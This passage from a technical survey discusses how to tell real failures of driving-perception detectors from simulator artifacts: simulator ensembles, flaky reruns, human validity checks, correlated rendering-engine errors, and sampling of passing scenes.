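*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* uses several simulators during the search instead of combining their results afterwards. On average, 70% of the failures found this way were valid, meaning that they occurred in all three simulators, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator. By this standard, more than half of the failures found in a single simulator depended on which simulator was used. These were also lane-keeping tests, and the study did not check the failures on a real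 vehicle.

Running every test twice takes a lot of computation, so *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler et al., 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether a fast, simplified simulator and a detailed one will agree, and uses the detailed one only when they may not. This found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. The method would be less useful for camera detectors, because the fast simulators replace the sensor images with the true positions of objects. It also counts a failure as genuine if CARLA or BeamNG confirms it, even though the failure could be an artifact of that simulator.

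### Repeating the run

A failure can also disappear when the same test is rerun unchanged. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image enhancements and parallel processing as possible causes of this random variation.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran random driving tests ten times each and counted those that passed in some runs and failed in others. The table shows the results for two of their requirements across three combinations of simulator and driving system. Pylot uses several neural networks alongside a conventional controller, while Transfuser uses one network for the whole task.

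| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Verdict varied: staying in lane | Verdict varied: distance from other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA with Pylot | 1,000 | 1% | 6% |
| CARLA with Transfuser | 100 | 40% | 4% |
| BeamNG with its own autopilot | 1,000 | 67% | 74% |

In another experiment with Pylot, running each test once revealed 19 distance failures, while running each test ten times revealed 66. The average failing test therefore probably failed in only about three of its ten runs. Running each test only once misses many of these intermittent failures, and many of the tests that do fail would pass on a second run.

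These tests covered whole vehicles rather than detectors alone, but camera images may have contributed to the variation. The networks always gave the same output for the same input. Amini and colleagues suggest that timing differences sometimes slightly changed the images the networks received, and they noticed that both simulators add random noise to every frame.

For a detector, the tester should render the scene again for each run, because rerunning the detector on a saved image would normally give the same result. If the detector misses the car in all ten renderings, the 95% lower limit on its miss rate is 74%. If it misses the car in three, the scene is probably close to the detection threshold, and the tester should record a failure rate instead of a single pass or fail, as in the GoMentum tests. A consistent miss can still be an artifact, because a badly rendered car may look equally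 bad in every rendering.

Discarding flaky tests, whose results vary between runs, can remove many plausible failures. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky CARLA tests and found only one that was physically impossible, in which the streets disappeared and left the car off the ground. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning around. The other 28 showed ordinary differences, such as hitting another vehicle in some runs but not in others. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky.

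### Asking people

People can check whether the object is visible and whether the scene is possible. The tester shows them the image without bounding boxes, asks them to mark every car, and then asks whether the scene could occur. The set should include scenes the detector handled correctly, so that people don't know which images it failed on.

If nobody can find the car in a rendered image, the label is probably wrong or the image is too poor for a fair test. If people find it easily, the detector has made an error on that image, but the rendering may still have caused the error, since people also recognise cars in crude drawings.

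Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, make a similar distinction. They call a generated image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels, even if it looks unrealistic. They asked 220 people to judge images from five generators, with two people per image. The networks under test classified handwritten digits, house numbers from street photographs and ImageNet photographs, so the study does not cover driving cameras or object detectors.

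People accepted 90% of the house-number images from one generator, Sinvad, but only 9% of the accepted images still showed the original digit. Most of Sinvad's supposed failures therefore relied on labels that were no longer correct. Translated driving images may also no longer match their original labels.

Automated checkers agreed with people 78% of the time overall, but an unfamiliar style could mislead them. Two checkers trained on the original photographs rejected all 46 of the black-and-white house numbers from another generator that both human judges had accepted. A checker trained on street photographs might also reject CARLA images because their style is unfamiliar. To reduce human work, *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) uses a classifier that compares pairs of images, and a person judges only those it cannot.

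Human judgement has limits too. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* warns that experts' verdicts on driving tests depend on their experience and can be subjective. The title *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) expresses a reasonable minimum standard, but it does not follow that a system can ignore what a human cannot see. A real camera might show a pedestrian whom nobody can see in a rendered night scene, so the tester should check the lighting before dropping the case.

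### One missed car, two possible causes

Suppose a detector trained on photographs misses a silver car partly hidden by a van, with a confidence of 0.30 against a threshold of 0.50. The van might hide too much of the car, or the engine might leave out the reflections on the car's paint, so that the car blends into the road. The invented results below show what the checks might give in each case.

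| Check | The van hides too much | The paint is drawn badly |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh renderings | 0.27–0.33 | 0.28–0.32 |
| Stronger anti-aliasing | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Sharper textures | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Lighting model with reflections | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Second engine | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Human judgement | Car visible, scene possible | Car visible, scene possible |
| Van moved aside, same drawing | 0.85 | 0.42 |

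Repeating the run and asking people rule out chance variation, a wrong label and an impossible scene, but these checks have the same results for both causes. Changing the lighting and using the second engine distinguish the two causes. Moving the van changes the scene, so it does not test for an artifact directly, but it helps confirm the diagnosis because the detector then finds the car in the first case and still misses it in the second.

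Occlusion and poor rendering can combine to cause a miss, as in the earlier example of the partly hidden sign. When they do, the tester should record both causes.

### Why two engines can agree and both be wrong

If the second engine also leaves out the reflections, the detector's confidence for the badly drawn car might be 0.33 instead of 0.71, and the tester would wrongly blame the van. Engines can share a fault because they use the same 3D models, simplify light in similar ways or receive the same impossible scene. A detector trained on photographs may also react to a feature common to most rendered images, such as unusually clean edges.

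Some evidence from other settings fits this concern. The lunar-rock detectors trained on rendered images gave nearly identical results with two reflectance models but different results on photographs. In the smart-light tests, two simulators missed the same physical failures.

Agreement between engines is useful only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose a detector would miss 100 of 1,000 objects in photographs, and that in each engine it misses 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. The table assumes that the two engines reveal real failures independently.

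| What the tester reports | Real failures found | False alarms | Recurrence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses in one engine | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Misses in both, with independent false alarms | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Misses in both, with identical false alarms | 64 | 90 | 42% |
| Misses in either, with independent false alarms | 96 | 171 | 36% |

Requiring both engines to agree nearly doubles the recurrence rate if their false alarms are independent, but removes 16 real failures and no false alarms if their false alarms are identical. The second renderer should therefore have separately made car models and compute light differently. A slow renderer such as Blender may be suitable, since the tester only needs to redraw the failures, not every image from the search.

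### Failures that clean images hide

Renderings without realistic sensor noise can hide real failures. If a pedestrian's dark coat differs from the wall behind it by only 10 brightness levels out of 255, noise that varies by 15 levels could obscure the outline in a night photograph. Glare, motion blur or a dirty lens could also hide the pedestrian. CARLA and BeamNG add some noise to their images, but the test may still be too easy if that noise doesn't match the real camera's.

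In Borg and colleagues' comparison, PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed the same pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC in 38 scenarios. An engineer who used only PreScan would have recorded those scenarios as safe. We can't tell which simulator was right without real images. The sensor models or the pedestrian's movements may also have caused the difference. Sorokin and colleagues consider it more serious for a less detailed simulator to miss a failure that a more detailed one reveals than to raise a false alarm, because a miss makes the search discard a promising scenario.

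Checking only the simulated failures cannot reveal failures that the simulation hides, so the tester must also sample scenes in which the detector succeeded. The tester can redraw a random sample of these scenes in a second engine and add noise, blur and exposure effects measured on the intended camera. Any new miss is a candidate for a photograph or a staged test. It may not be a real failure, because the added effects could be too strong.

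The sample of redrawn scenes has to be large. Suppose a search of 10,000 scenes finds 50 failures, and the tester redraws 300 of the 9,950 passing scenes without finding a new miss. The 95% upper limit on the rate of such misses is about 1%, so there could be roughly 100 among the passing scenes, twice as many as the search found. The check also reveals only failures that the second engine or the added effects can reproduce. If neither includes headlight glare on a wet road, a pedestrian lost in that glare will still count as detected.
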